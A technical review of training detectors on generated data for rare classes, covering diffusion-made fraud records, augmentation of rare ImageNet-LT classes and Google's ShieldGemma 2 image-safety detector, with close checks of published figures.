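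CatBoost with Quantile-TabDDPM had the most striking score, a precision of 0.976. Talha and colleagues give its F1 as 0.889, but that precision and a recall of 0.851 make 0.909. It caught the same number of frauds as CatBoost with ordinary TabDDPM and raised nine fewer false alarms. Both generators supplied the same share of frauds, so a difference in threshold shouldn't explain the difference in false alarms.

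Chance and tuning might explain the differences between the methods' scores. The figures come from a single split of the data. When Talha and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten random splits, the average F1 for CatBoost was 0.864, almost the same as SMOTE's 0.863 from one split. XGBoost averaged 0.875 over ten runs and 0.859 over thirty. They repeated only their own method, so nobody can tell whether the scores for SMOTE or TabDDPM would have risen or fallen. The recall figures also imply that the test sets held 47 frauds for the two diffusion models, 49 for SMOTE and 46 for CTGAN, so the methods were not all tested on the same frauds. The study has no result for a detector trained without added frauds, so it is impossible to say what any of the generators contributed.

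Talha and colleagues also point to CTGAN as an example of an unstable trade-off. With a detector called EasyEnsemble, it reached a recall of 0.935 at a precision of only 0.053, catching 43 of 46 frauds and raising about 770 false alarms. SMOTE had almost the same results with that detector, with a recall of 0.939 and a precision of 0.055. EasyEnsemble trains each of its parts on equal numbers of frauds and legitimate payments, so it shifts the scores heavily whatever records the developer adds. The low precision probably comes from a threshold that nobody corrected, although this doesn't explain why the two diffusion models did much better with the same detector.

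AUC should help here, since it depends only on the order of the scores. In the same study, SMOTE has an AUC of 0.918 with four of the five detectors, well below the 0.976 to 0.988 for Quantile-TabDDPM. But 0.918 is what the calculation gives when someone feeds it yes-or-no decisions instead of scores:

AUC from decisions = (1 + recall − false positive rate) / 2

With those four detectors, SMOTE had a recall of 0.837 and a false positive rate close to zero. Averaging the recall with one minus the false positive rate gives 0.918. The same formula fits SMOTE's result with the fifth detector, but not the diffusion figures, so those must have been calculated from the detectors' scores. Comparing the two sets of figures therefore doesn't show which method ranks payments better.

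Qian and colleagues seem to have made the same mistake on a different dataset, 590,000 transactions from a public competition, of which 3.5% are frauds. They report an AUC of 0.801 for a random forest trained on real data and 0.824 for one trained on diffusion output alone, but only the 0.801 matches the formula for AUC based on yes-or-no decisions. Recall is easier to compare, and it was 0.604 with real data and 0.286 with diffusion output. The test set has 4,131 frauds, so chance accounts for only about 1.5 percentage points either way, and the loss is large and reliable. However, the experiment tested replacing real records, while a bank that adds generated frauds keeps its real ones.

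### Near-perfect scores on network attacks

Denial-of-service attacks flood a server with traffic or tie up its connections until legitimate users can't reach it. *Diffusion-Driven Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Enhanced DoS/DDoS Attack Classification* (Aravind B, Sai Surya Teja N and colleagues, 2026) used generated records to detect these attacks in CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of network traffic. The researchers kept 917,106 records in six classes, one of harmless traffic and five of attacks. Three of the attack classes were rare, with 5,499 to 10,293 records each. The researchers trained a separate TabDDPM for each rare class, generated 30,000 records from each model, and trained a neural network to tell the six classes apart.

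The average F1 over the six classes was 0.86 without added records, 0.89 with SMOTE and 0.989 with diffusion. Nearly all of the improvement came from the rare attacks, and the largest was for one called GoldenEye:

| Added records | Precision for GoldenEye | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.298 | 0.979 | 0.453 |
| SMOTE | 0.641 | 0.993 | 0.780 |
| Diffusion | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.989 |

These numbers don't match the paper's text, which gives the three F1 scores as 0.439, 0.789 and "99.93". The conclusion describes the original detector's recall on rare attacks as poor, but it was between 0.96 and 0.98, and the detector's actual weakness was precision.

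The diffusion run's overall accuracy is also inconsistent with its recall figures. Accuracy is the average of the recall figures, weighted by class size. For the original detector and for SMOTE, this calculation agrees with the published accuracy to within 0.05 percentage points. For the diffusion run it gives 98.6%, or 98.7% if the test set included generated records, but Aravind B and colleagues report 98.9%. The gap corresponds to several hundred test records, so at least one published figure must be wrong.

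The direction of the change is even harder to explain. Adding 30,000 GoldenEye records multiplies that attack's odds by about four, which should produce more false alarms, but they almost disappeared. Some of the original false alarms were also harmless for a system that only has to detect attacks, because they were Hulk attacks, a common type, mislabelled as GoldenEye. If the test set was a fifth of the data, the original detector wrongly applied the GoldenEye label about 4,750 times. Errors on classes other than GoldenEye and Hulk total only about 3,400, so at least 1,300 of those false alarms must have been Hulk attacks.

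One possible explanation is that the diffusion run had an easier test. Aravind B and colleagues report setting aside 20% of the data for testing in the other two runs, but they describe no such split for the diffusion run. They also count 40,293 GoldenEye records after augmentation, which is 30,000 plus every real one, including those that should have been in the test set. The training times suggest that the runs differed in other ways, since the original detector took 39 minutes, compared with 17 for the diffusion run and 9 for SMOTE, although it had the fewest records. This doesn't prove that the test was flawed, but the experiment needs to be repeated with a documented split before anyone relies on the scores.

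### How test data leak into training

Data leakage occurs when information about the test set reaches the detector during training. Oversampling makes this easy to do by accident. Suppose a researcher applies SMOTE to the whole card dataset before splitting it. A fraud that lands in the test set has already served as an endpoint for hundreds of generated records, most of which land in the training set. The detector is then tested on records that closely resemble ones it trained on.

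Hayat and Magnier (2025), in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, made this mistake on purpose. They balanced the card data with SMOTE before splitting it, then trained a very small neural network. The network reached a precision of 0.976 and a recall of 0.939 with no hidden layer. Adding one hidden layer of 16 neurons raised precision to 0.992 and recall to 0.999, better than many elaborate published systems.

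Another flaw is that half of the test records were frauds, and only one in 578 of those frauds was real. Even if the detectors kept the same recall and false positive rate on real payments, precision at the true prevalence would be about 7% without the hidden layer and 18% with it. Hayat and Magnier didn't run a clean version of the experiment, so they can't separate the inflation caused by leakage from that caused by the unrealistic prevalence.

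The problem appears to be common. Hayat and Magnier reviewed 20 approaches to card fraud and found or suspected that about half balanced the data before splitting it. They could only suspect this in some cases because many papers don't describe the order of their steps. One of the reviewed systems combined SMOTE with XGBoost and had a recall of 100%, which is suspiciously high.

A generator can also leak test data into the detector's training set, in a way that is harder to see. Even if every test record is real and kept out of that set, the generator may have trained on one and produced a close copy that ends up there. The developer has to split the data before training the generator, as Le and Talha and colleagues did.

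Leakage probably inflated one of Qian and colleagues' results with their region-based generator. They divided the competition data into three clusters to imitate three banks. A detector trained on the second cluster found only 5.5% of the frauds in the first. After they added generated records from all three clusters, it found 98.8%. Some of the added records came from the cluster they were testing on, so the detector had indirect information about the test data. The 98.8% recall is also far above the 60.4% that a detector trained on all the real data achieved on the ordinary test set. Leakage may not fully explain the results, because recall on the third cluster stayed near 8% even though the added records included some from that cluster.

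Ihsan and colleagues' description of PCAForest also leaves it unclear whether the detector trained on test records. The printed algorithm trains the generator on all the frauds. It then splits the enlarged dataset again but tests on the original test set, which would put about 70% of the test records into the detector's training data. Elsewhere they say they split the data first. The results support that statement. A random forest nearly always classifies its own training records correctly, so such a leak would have pushed recall above 0.9, but PCAForest reached only 0.76.

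However, they used the test set to choose their best results. For each method, they report the highest test score over twelve amounts of generated data. On the card data, the best F1 was 0.88 for AttentionForest and 0.87 for SMOTE, and picking the best of twelve scores can easily create a difference that small. Choosing the amount on a validation set would have avoided this problem.

### The case against oversampling

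Hassanat, Tarawneh and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Oversampling for Class Imbalance Learning*, object to adding generated records at all. They argue that a generated record may look like a fraud, but nobody has checked that it is one, and a real payment with the same details might be legitimate. Researchers then judge the method by the detector's laboratory scores without checking whether the labels were right, and the harm appears only once the detector is in use. Hassanat and colleagues worry about this most in medicine.

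One study tested the labels of oversampled records by hiding part of the majority class, running an oversampling method on the remaining data, and then bringing the hidden examples back. It compared each generated record with the real minority examples and the majority ones to see which it resembled more. After testing more than 70 methods on three datasets, the study concluded that all of them produced records that most likely belonged to the majority class. It advises against oversampling in real applications.

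Many real frauds would fail this test too. Even in a region of the card data where a fraud is ten times as likely to fall as a legitimate payment, legitimate payments would outnumber frauds by 58 to 1. The nearest neighbour of a fraud there, whether real or perfectly generated, would almost certainly be a legitimate payment. Kuo and Motsch found substantial overlap of this kind when they mapped the card data. A fairer version would apply the same check to real frauds that the generator never received, and count against the generator only the difference between their failure rate and that of the generated frauds.

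Generated frauds can help a bank's detector even in regions where most payments are legitimate. When a missed fraud costs twenty times as much as a false alarm, the bank should flag payments that have a one-in-twenty chance of being fraudulent. Adding frauds to regions that contain both kinds of payment pushes the detector towards flagging such payments, just as class weights do. Whether this pushes it too far depends on the threshold.

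The objection is much stronger when the generator puts frauds where real ones never occur, because the detector then learns to flag honest customers without catching more fraud. Hassanat and colleagues are also right that a good score proves little if the test set contains generated records. But a test on only real payments does measure the harm they describe, since wrongly labelled training records would cause false alarms. Yousefimehr and colleagues surveyed balancing methods and found no single best one. The results on the card data fit that finding better than a general ban on added records, because doubling the number of frauds did no visible harm and may have helped a little.

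### Fraud after the training data end

A random split can make the test too easy even when there is no leakage. Hayat and Magnier criticise most fraud studies for ignoring time. A bank trains on past payments and has to catch future frauds, but a random split puts payments from the same hour into both the training set and the test set. If a criminal used one stolen card several times in an afternoon, some of those payments may be in each set. The card data cover only two days, so the best available test would be to train the detector on the first day and check it on the second. None of the studies of generated card fraud described above did this, and Kuo and Motsch removed the time column because they thought it might encourage overfitting.

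Testing on a later period is especially important when the training data includes generated records. At a 90:10 mix, more than 98% of the frauds in the training set are variations on a few hundred old ones. If fraudsters change their methods, these variations could hurt the detector by tying it more closely to the old methods than the real frauds alone would. They could also help by making it less dependent on the exact details of each past fraud. Testing on a random split of two days of data from September 2013 can't show which effect occurs.

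## How text-to-image models fill out rare image classes

A text-to-image model brings in knowledge from outside the developer's own data, whereas a generator trained on one bank's payments can only rework what those payments contain. Stable Diffusion, the open model used in most of the experiments below, was trained on about two billion captioned pictures from the web. A developer with five photographs of a yawl, a type of sailing boat, can use it to generate yawls in fog or seen from above, even if none of the photographs shows either. Researchers mostly study the method on animals, vehicles and household objects, where they can publish the generated images and compare them with real ones.

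Diffusion works much the same way for images as for payments. An encoder compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent. The program adds and removes noise in the latent, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. The network also receives the prompt as a list of numbers, in place of the class label used in a fraud generator.

### Guidance

To make pictures follow the prompt more closely, the program runs the network twice at each step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

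ε̂ = ε_θ(z_t) + w[ε_θ(z_t, c) − ε_θ(z_t)]

Here z_t is the noisy latent, c is the prompt and w is the guidance scale. At w = 1, the result is the prediction with the prompt. If the network predicts noise of 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the guided prediction at Stable Diffusion's default scale of 7.5 is 0.95.

Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*, write guidance in terms of probabilities. Their version implies that the generator produces a picture x roughly in proportion to

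p(x) × p(c | x)^w

where p(x) is how common the picture is and p(c | x) is how strongly it suggests the prompt. Take two equally common pictures of cats. One is a typical portrait that suggests "cat" with probability 0.9, and the other shows a cat half hidden behind a sofa, with probability 0.3. At w = 1 the generator makes the portrait three times as often. At w = 7.5 it makes the portrait about 3,800 times as often.

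High guidance suits someone who wants one good picture, but a classifier also has to recognise less typical images, such as a half-hidden cat. Shin, Kang and Park (2023), in *Fill-Up*, measured how guidance affects accuracy on 100 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a classifier only on generated images and tested it on real ones. With prompts that just asked for a photo of the class, accuracy was 59.9% at a guidance scale of 1 and 41.5% at 7.5. Lower guidance gave higher accuracy for all eight ways of generating images that they tried. Varying the prompts was a poor substitute for lowering guidance. Of three ways to vary them, only one helped at high guidance and none helped at low guidance.

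### What counts as rare in ImageNet-LT

ImageNet-LT is a subset of ImageNet in which some classes are deliberately made rare. It has 115,846 training photographs, with between 5 and 1,280 per class. Researchers usually report accuracy separately for the rarest classes, those with fewer than 20 training images. The test set has the same number of images for every class.

Accuracy on the rarest classes is therefore their recall. As with fraud, a developer can raise it without any new examples by shifting the scores towards rare classes, and a test set with equal classes rewards this. A common method is Balanced Softmax, which builds the class sizes into training:

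p_j = n_j e^(η_j) / Σ_i n_i e^(η_i)

Here n_j is the number of training images in class j and η_j is the network's raw score for that class. Because n_j already accounts for how common the class is, the network doesn't need to give common classes higher raw scores. The developer drops the n terms when classifying new images, which shifts the log-odds between the largest and smallest classes by ln(1,280/5), or about 5.5. With ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, Balanced Softmax alone raises accuracy on the rarest classes from 5.8% to 32.1%, so a generator is worth using only if it raises accuracy above 32.1%.

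These classes, which include red wine, bubbles and comic books, are rare in the benchmark, but the web has plenty of pictures of them. A pretrained generator would probably help much less with classes that are rare everywhere.

### Learning a new word for each class

Class names can make poor prompts. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues found that "sorrel", a kind of horse in ImageNet, produced pictures of the plant. "Carpenter's plane" produced wooden aeroplanes, and "toucan" produced mostly drawings.

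Shin and colleagues avoid class names with a method called Textual Inversion. It leaves the whole generator unchanged and learns only a new "word", a list of numbers that stands for the class in the prompt. Their full procedure, Fill-Up, works like this:

1. Start with a random word and place it in the prompt "a photo of a *".
2. Run the usual diffusion training on real images of the class, but adjust only the word.
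3. Generate images at a guidance scale of 1 until each class has 2,600 images in total.
4. Train the classifier on this filled-up dataset, then fine-tune it on the real images alone, with Balanced Softmax both times.

Each word consists of 3,072 numbers, four times as many as usual. Words of the usual length worked less well, and words longer than 3,072 numbers worked no better. With so few numbers to adjust, a handful of photographs can be enough.

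Fill-Up reached 63.7% accuracy on ImageNet-LT overall and 54.6% on the rarest classes. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet reaches 76.1% overall. The learned words account for only part of the improvement. When Shin and colleagues filled each class up to 1,300 images, ordinary prompts gave 53.3% overall and learned words gave 55.6%. Doubling the number of images raised the latter to 57.1%. The remaining 6.6 points came from Balanced Softmax and random distortions of the training images, and perhaps from the final fine-tuning.

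### Generating images that the classifier finds hard

A classifier learns little from an image that it already labels correctly with confidence. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues therefore train a classifier on the real images first and let its scores steer the generator. At each step the latent moves in the direction

∇ log p(x) + γ ∇ log p(y | x) + ω ∇C(x)

where ∇ means the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The first two terms are ordinary guidance towards class y, with scale γ. The last one, with strength ω, favours images that score highly on C, a measure of how useful an image would be to the classifier. The measure that worked best was entropy:

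C = −Σ_j p_j ln p_j

where p_j is the classifier's probability for class j. If it gives one class 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.06. If it gives each of them 50%, the entropy is 0.69. The feedback thus pushes the generator towards images that leave the classifier undecided.

The classifier needs a clean picture, but halfway through the process the program has only a noisy latent. The program therefore uses the predicted noise to estimate the finished latent, decodes that estimate and passes the resulting picture to the classifier.

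To avoid mistakes like the sorrel plant, the generator also receives a numerical description of a random real image from the class. This alone made the output too uniform, so the program blanks out random parts of the description. On a validation set, accuracy on the rarest classes was 50.7% with text alone, 49.5% with the real image added, 54.8% with random blanking as well, and 57.7% once entropy feedback was also added. Blanking helped the rarest classes more than feedback, but feedback produced the largest gain averaged over all classes, raising accuracy from 60.2% to 65.7%.

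On the test set, the full method reached 59.1% on the rarest classes and 64.7% overall, compared with 50.3% and 57.9% for text-only generation. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also report beating Fill-Up by one point overall with half as many generated images. But they used a ResNeXt-50, which is newer and usually somewhat more accurate than the ResNet-50 used for the Fill-Up figures, so the images may not explain that point, and the gain over text-only generation is better evidence for their method.

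The method carries a risk because an image may confuse the classifier simply by not showing the right object. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues warn that strong feedback can push pictures of chameleons out of the chameleon class. The classifier would then learn from wrong labels, which Hassanat and colleagues fear from oversampling in general.

Images generated with entropy feedback also resembled the real images least as a group, by the usual statistical measures, but the classifier trained on them performed best. This departure from the real pattern is deliberate, unlike a fraud generator's errors, and it puts extra examples near the borders between classes.

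### Borrowing from the common classes

Some organisations, such as hospitals and armies, may not want to rely on a generator trained on outside data. *DiffuLT* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains a diffusion model from scratch on only the imbalanced dataset, with the class label as an input. Everything the model adds to a rare class must come from that class's few images or from the other classes.

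Shao and colleagues also compared training the generator on rare classes alone with training it on all classes, which the fraud studies did not do. They used CIFAR100-LT, an imbalanced set of small images in 100 classes. Without generated images, accuracy on the less common classes was 25.0%. A generator trained only on those classes raised it to 26.0%, and adding all the common classes to the generator's training data raised it to 32.8%. Almost all of the gain therefore came from including the common classes.

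To encourage this borrowing, they add a term to the loss that penalises the network for predicting very different noise when only the class label changes. They then discard generated images that look harmful, and tried three ways of finding them:

- the pixel-by-pixel distance to the nearest real image of the same class
- the same distance, but between features that a classifier extracts from the images
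- the probability that a classifier trained on the real images gives to the intended label

The last method worked best and also took the least computation, because it doesn't compare generated images with every real image. The best threshold was a probability of one in two million, which removed about a quarter of the 39,153 generated images. The low threshold makes sense because the first classifier has learned little about rare classes and may give even good images of them very low scores. A threshold a hundred times higher removed more than half of the images and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

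During training, a mistake on a generated image counts 0.3 times as much as one on a real image. On CIFAR100-LT, overall accuracy rose from 38.3% to 45.6% with generated images, to 48.4% with the lower weight and to 50.7% with filtering. Shao and colleagues report the best of ten filter settings as their main result, so the 50.7% is probably slightly too high.

For ImageNet-LT they left out both the extra loss term and the filtering. The results are still well above those of Balanced Softmax:

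| Method on ImageNet-LT | Rarest classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only, ResNet-50 | 5.8% | 41.6% |
| Balanced Softmax, ResNet-50 | 32.1% | 51.0% |
| DiffuLT, ResNet-50 | 39.2% | 56.2% |
| Fill-Up, ResNet-50 | 54.6% | 63.7% |
| Entropy feedback, ResNeXt-50 | 59.1% | 64.7% |

The 15-point gap between DiffuLT and Fill-Up on the rarest classes is only a rough estimate of how much the outside pictures help, because Fill-Up also uses Balanced Softmax and fills each class up to 2,600 images instead of 300.

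Two later papers describe how generators trained on imbalanced data fail on rare classes. In *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025), a standard diffusion model overfitted the rare classes and produced nearly identical images close to the training ones. In *CORAL* (2025), Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues found that the network's internal representations of rare classes overlap with those of common ones, so images of rare classes show features that don't belong to them. They get better and more varied images by separating the representations, whereas Shao and colleagues encourage sharing between classes. Both could be right, because images of a rare animal can usefully share lighting and backgrounds with images of a common one, but not markings.

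### Moving from generated images to real ones

Liang, Bhardwaj and Zhou (2024), in *Diffusion Curriculum*, start from a real photograph with some noise added, instead of from pure noise. Their method, DisCL, sets the starting step with an image-guidance level λ between 0 and 1:

starting step = (1 − λ) × total number of steps

With 1,000 steps, λ = 0.7 means starting at step 300, where much of the photograph remains, so the result resembles it. At λ = 0.1, the process starts at step 900 and the prompt determines almost everything in the picture. Low values therefore give more variety than high values, but the pictures may not look much like the dataset.

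DisCL starts training the classifier on images with low λ and gradually moves to high λ, so the classifier learns the general look of a class first and finishes on images close to the real ones. Before training, DisCL discards images that don't match their prompts, using CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text. On ImageNet-LT, a slightly stricter or looser cut-off score changed accuracy on the rarest classes by less than a percentage point.

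Liang and colleagues used ResNet-10, a smaller classifier, so their figures are lower than those above:

| Training method | Rarest classes | Common classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 4.40% | 57.70% | 35.80% |
| CUDA | 6.58% | 57.49% | 36.30% |
| Images generated from text only | 17.90% | 56.63% | 39.10% |
| All values of λ at once | 19.17% | 56.77% | 39.40% |
| DisCL | 23.64% | 56.78% | 39.82% |
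| Balanced Softmax, no generated images | 19.29% | 51.14% | 39.80% |
| Balanced Softmax and DisCL | 21.36% | 52.68% | 41.33% |

They highlight a rise on the rarest classes from 6.58% with CUDA, an older method that distorts real images by varying amounts during training, to 23.64%. With no augmentation, the figure is 4.40%.

The order of the images seems to matter, since accuracy on the rarest classes was only 18.36% when training ran from high λ to low. But Balanced Softmax reached 19.29% without generating any images, and its overall accuracy was within 0.02 points of DisCL's. Most of the rise may therefore come from correcting for class size. DisCL reduced accuracy on the common classes much less, while Balanced Softmax did better on the classes in between. Adding DisCL to Balanced Softmax raised overall accuracy by 1.5 points, which is a fairer estimate of what the generated images contribute.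 On iNaturalist, a naturally imbalanced set of plant and animal photographs, Balanced Softmax scored 50.30% with DisCL and 50.23% with CUDA.

### More images and newer generators

Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) reported an early success in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*. They fine-tuned Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, on all of ImageNet and generated 1.2 million images. A ResNet-50 scored 76.39% when trained on real images, 69.24% on generated ones and 78.17% on both. The same 69.24% appears in their results for a simpler training recipe, under which real images gave 73.09%, so the true gap may be nearer four points than seven.

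Adding more generated images soon stopped helping. With four for every real image, accuracy was slightly lower than with real images alone, and with nine it fell to 73.7% for the higher-resolution images. Stronger classifiers also gained less from generated images, in one case only 0.29 points.

Generators have since become much better at making convincing pictures, but not at making training data. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen open models released between 2022 and 2025. The study trained classifiers only on images that these models generated from the names of 200 ImageNet classes, then tested them on real photographs. Images from newer generators tended to produce worse classifiers. The decline was even clearer for locating objects in a picture. On that task, models trained on real images scored 20.2 out of 100, compared with 11.9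 for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and 3.1 for images from Qwen-Image (2025).

The newer models follow prompts more closely and tend to give similar, polished pictures for the same short prompt. This resembles the effect of a high guidance scale, although all the models ran at the same low scale of 2. Detailed captions restored much of the variety, but Adamkiewicz and colleagues wrote them by having a language model describe real photographs, and a developer short of real images may not have such photographs. Captions also did little for fine texture, partly because of compression. When the researchers passed real photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder and decoder before training, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 70.5%, and the accuracy of a classifier that used only fine detail fell from 51.6% to 37.6%.

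These experiments replaced real images entirely, so a developer who adds generated images to real ones may lose less. Still, Fill-Up, the feedback method and DisCL all used versions of Stable Diffusion from 2023 or earlier, and a newer generator might make these methods work less well.

Classifiers can still tell generated images from real ones. In *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025), a classifier did so with over 98% accuracy even though the generator had trained on the same real images. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk found near-perfect separation between real pictures of big cats and bears and those made by four recent generators. They prove that when the two kinds of image don't overlap, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be almost perfect on generated images and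 almost always wrong on real ones. To demonstrate this, they trained a classifier on correctly labeled generated images and real images with inverted labels. Its error rate was at most 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones.

Nobody would train a classifier like that by accident. Across 90 ordinary networks trained only on generated images, those that did better on generated test images usually did better on real ones too. But a test that uses only generated images can't rule out that a classifier will fail on real ones, so Odunlami and colleagues recommend validating rigorously on real data.

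### Retrieving real images instead

If a generator's useful information comes from its training pictures, a developer could skip the generator and search those pictures directly. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and LAION-2B, the public collection of two billion captioned images it was trained on. They searched the collection for captions that contained a class name, or for images and captions that CLIP scored as similar to it. They then kept the best-matching 30% of each class and filtered the generated images in the same way.

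Generated and retrieved images differed most clearly on a task of telling aircraft models apart. A CLIP classifier started at 64.9%. Fine-tuning it on 139,000 generated images raised this to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. It took about 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved ones. Retrieved images did at least as well as generated ones on all five tasks, and adding generated images to the full set of retrieved aircraft images made the classifier worse.

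Generated images were worse training data than retrieved photographs partly because the generator got details wrong. An Airbus A320 has one engine under each wing, but many of the generated ones had a different arrangement. Generated images also contain small flaws such as blurred edges. To separate the two causes, Geng and colleagues added noise to retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which introduced the flaws but kept most of the content. Even slight flaws reduced accuracy on aircraft. But photographs with heavy flaws and the right engines gave better accuracy than fully generated images, so the wrong details mattered too.

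None of the four designs tested on ImageNet-LT was compared with real web pictures of the rare classes, which would have been easy to find, so the results don't show whether generated images work better than real ones. A classifier can also draw on web data directly, through CLIP. When Askari-Hemmat and colleagues started from a classifier that already used CLIP, their generated images raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 59.3% to 64.3%, but overall accuracy only from 77.2% to 77.3%.

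Retrieval requires access to the original images. A hospital may share a generator but not its patients' scans, and many companies keep their training data secret. Geng and colleagues accept that generated images remain useful in such cases. For violent or hateful images that are legal to hold, a platform can often search its own uploads, so retrieval remains a serious alternative to generating them.

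Most developers cannot use retrieval for CSAM because they are not allowed to hold the images it would find. For the same reason, they could not directly test whether training on generated images had worked.

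## Detectors of violent and sexual images trained on generated pictures

Developers can usually legally hold violent pictures and sexual pictures of adults, so they can train a detector on generated pictures and check it on real ones. The best-documented example is ShieldGemma 2, an open detector that Google released in March 2025 and described in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025). It covers sexually explicit images, violence and gore, and dangerous content, such as images that promote terrorism.

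ShieldGemma 2 is a vision-language model, which takes a picture and text as input and answers in text. Google fine-tuned it from Gemma 3, a general model with 4 billion parameters, to judge whether a picture breaks a written policy. Platforms can use Google's three policies or write their own, but Google trained the model only on its own three.

### How Google made the training pictures

The process starts from a policy and needs no collection of harmful pictures:

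1. The developers write down the policy, its exceptions and a few sample cases.
2. Software expands the policy into taxonomies, which are branching lists of topics, settings, regions, groups of people and picture styles.
3. It combines entries from these lists into descriptions of images.
4. Google's Imagen turns the descriptions into about 10,000 pictures per policy.
5. Gemini 2 Flash, a more capable Google model, decides whether each picture breaks the policy.

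*Orchestrating Synthetic Data with Reasoning* introduced the general method, called Simula. The taxonomies are meant to keep the generator from producing the same few scenes repeatedly. Twenty topics, ten settings, ten regions and five styles would give 10,000 combinations. But the pictures won't include any kind of violence that the taxonomies omit.

Gemini labels each picture after Imagen has made it, so a picture that came out harmless doesn't enter the training data as harmful. Google's team gave Gemini the policy and a few worked examples, and had it break each decision into smaller questions. Using Gemini saves a great deal of human labelling, but the detector will probably learn Gemini's mistakes.

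The team also added 120,000 real pictures from WebLI, Google's collection of about 10 billion captioned web images. They kept pictures whose captions had more than a 10% chance of breaking a policy, according to a text classifier. Because this threshold was so low, many of the pictures were probably harmless. Real pictures outnumbered the roughly 30,000 generated ones by four to one, not counting an extra set of borderline cases.

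The borderline cases target the mistakes of ShieldGemma 1, an earlier detector that classifies only text. The team generated pictures from image descriptions that ShieldGemma 1 and a much larger Gemini-based model classified differently, in either direction. These descriptions are difficult to classify as text, but some of the pictures may have been easy for an image detector, because an ambiguous description can produce an unambiguous picture.

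To get a score instead of a bare yes or no, the software compares the model's log-likelihoods for the two answers:

score = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

Raising T or α pulls the score towards 0.5. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 90% and "No" 10%, then with T = 1 the score is 0.90 when α = 0 and 0.83 when α = 0.1. Each platform can then choose its own threshold.

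### What the scores show

Google's internal test set has about 500 pictures per policy. All figures in this table are percentages:

| Policy | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 without borderline cases | F1 of the original Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 87.6 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 82.5 |
| Dangerous | 95.6 | 91.9 | 93.7 | 91.3 | 84.2 |
| Violent | 80.3 | 90.4 | 85.0 | 82.3 | 80.1 |

Removing the borderline cases from the training set lowered F1 by 2 to 3 points for dangerous and violent content and didn't change it for sexual content. Including them mostly improved precision. On the violent test pictures, the detector trained with them raised about ten fewer false alarms and caught roughly one more violent picture. Removing them also made the training set smaller, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the difficulty of these cases and how much from having more pictures.

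Fine-tuning on real and generated pictures together raised F1 by 5 to 10 points over the original Gemma 3. Google published no version trained on the 120,000 real pictures alone, so the generated pictures could account for most of the gain or almost none of it.

The internal test pictures also came from a generation pipeline like the one that made the training pictures. Both sets may share Imagen's typical lighting and composition, and the same taxonomies may have shaped them. High scores show that the detector works well on this sort of picture, which is useful for screening an image generator's output, but they are weaker evidence that it works well on photographs people upload.

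The test set also contains a far higher share of harmful pictures than a platform would normally see. Its figures for violence imply a false positive rate of about 10%. If 1% of uploads were violent, and a detector had that rate and the same recall, only 8% of the pictures it flagged would be violent. Real uploads would probably cause fewer false alarms, because the harmless pictures in the test came from a process designed to probe the policy's limits.

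Google also tested ShieldGemma 2 on pictures from an outside dataset, *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which contains 10,146 real and generated pictures that three researchers labelled by hand. Google took 603 pictures from the relevant categories and relabelled them under its own, narrower policies. On sexual content, ShieldGemma 2 had an F1 of 64.2%, against 57.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 50.4% for Gemma 3.

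The fall in F1 from 88.6% to 64.2% may reflect a smaller share of sexual pictures in the outside test rather than a failure to generalise. Sexual pictures made up 39% of the internal test, and relabelling removed many of the positive examples from the outside one. With the same recall and false positive rate, F1 would drop to 64% if only about 8% of the pictures were sexual. Google doesn't give the share, so the detector may have done just as well on the new pictures or considerably worse.

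Google reported only false positive rates for dangerous and violent content, 11.3% and 4.1% respectively, because so few pictures still counted as either. On dangerous content, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o mini raised fewer false alarms than ShieldGemma 2, but each found only 80% of the harmful pictures, while ShieldGemma 2 found them all. A recall of 80% could mean that there were only five dangerous pictures and each of the two models missed one.

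*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested ShieldGemma 2 on UnsafeBench under OpenAI's broader content policy. It reached an F1 of 72.9% for sexual content and 57.5% for violence. The paper's own detector, trained largely on real web pictures, reached 89.0% and 70.5%. That detector is also larger and started from a different model, and Google trained ShieldGemma 2 on its own definitions, which exclude pictures that the broader policy forbids. The comparison therefore doesn't show that real pictures are better training data.

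### A larger mixture from 2026

In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used far more generated pictures than Google did. They collected 211.4 million web pictures and generated another 26.8 million with seven models, because many harmful scenes are too rare online to collect systematically. They excluded pictures that their filters flagged as showing minors or identifiable faces.

Wang and colleagues then removed near-duplicates from both sources and kept pictures that resembled at least one of more than 8,480 written scenes. Two large models independently labelled each remaining picture, and the researchers discarded any on which the models disagreed. This gives cleaner labels but removes many of the difficult cases that a detector most needs to learn. The final training data include 228,727 judgements of pictures alone and many more of pictures combined with text.

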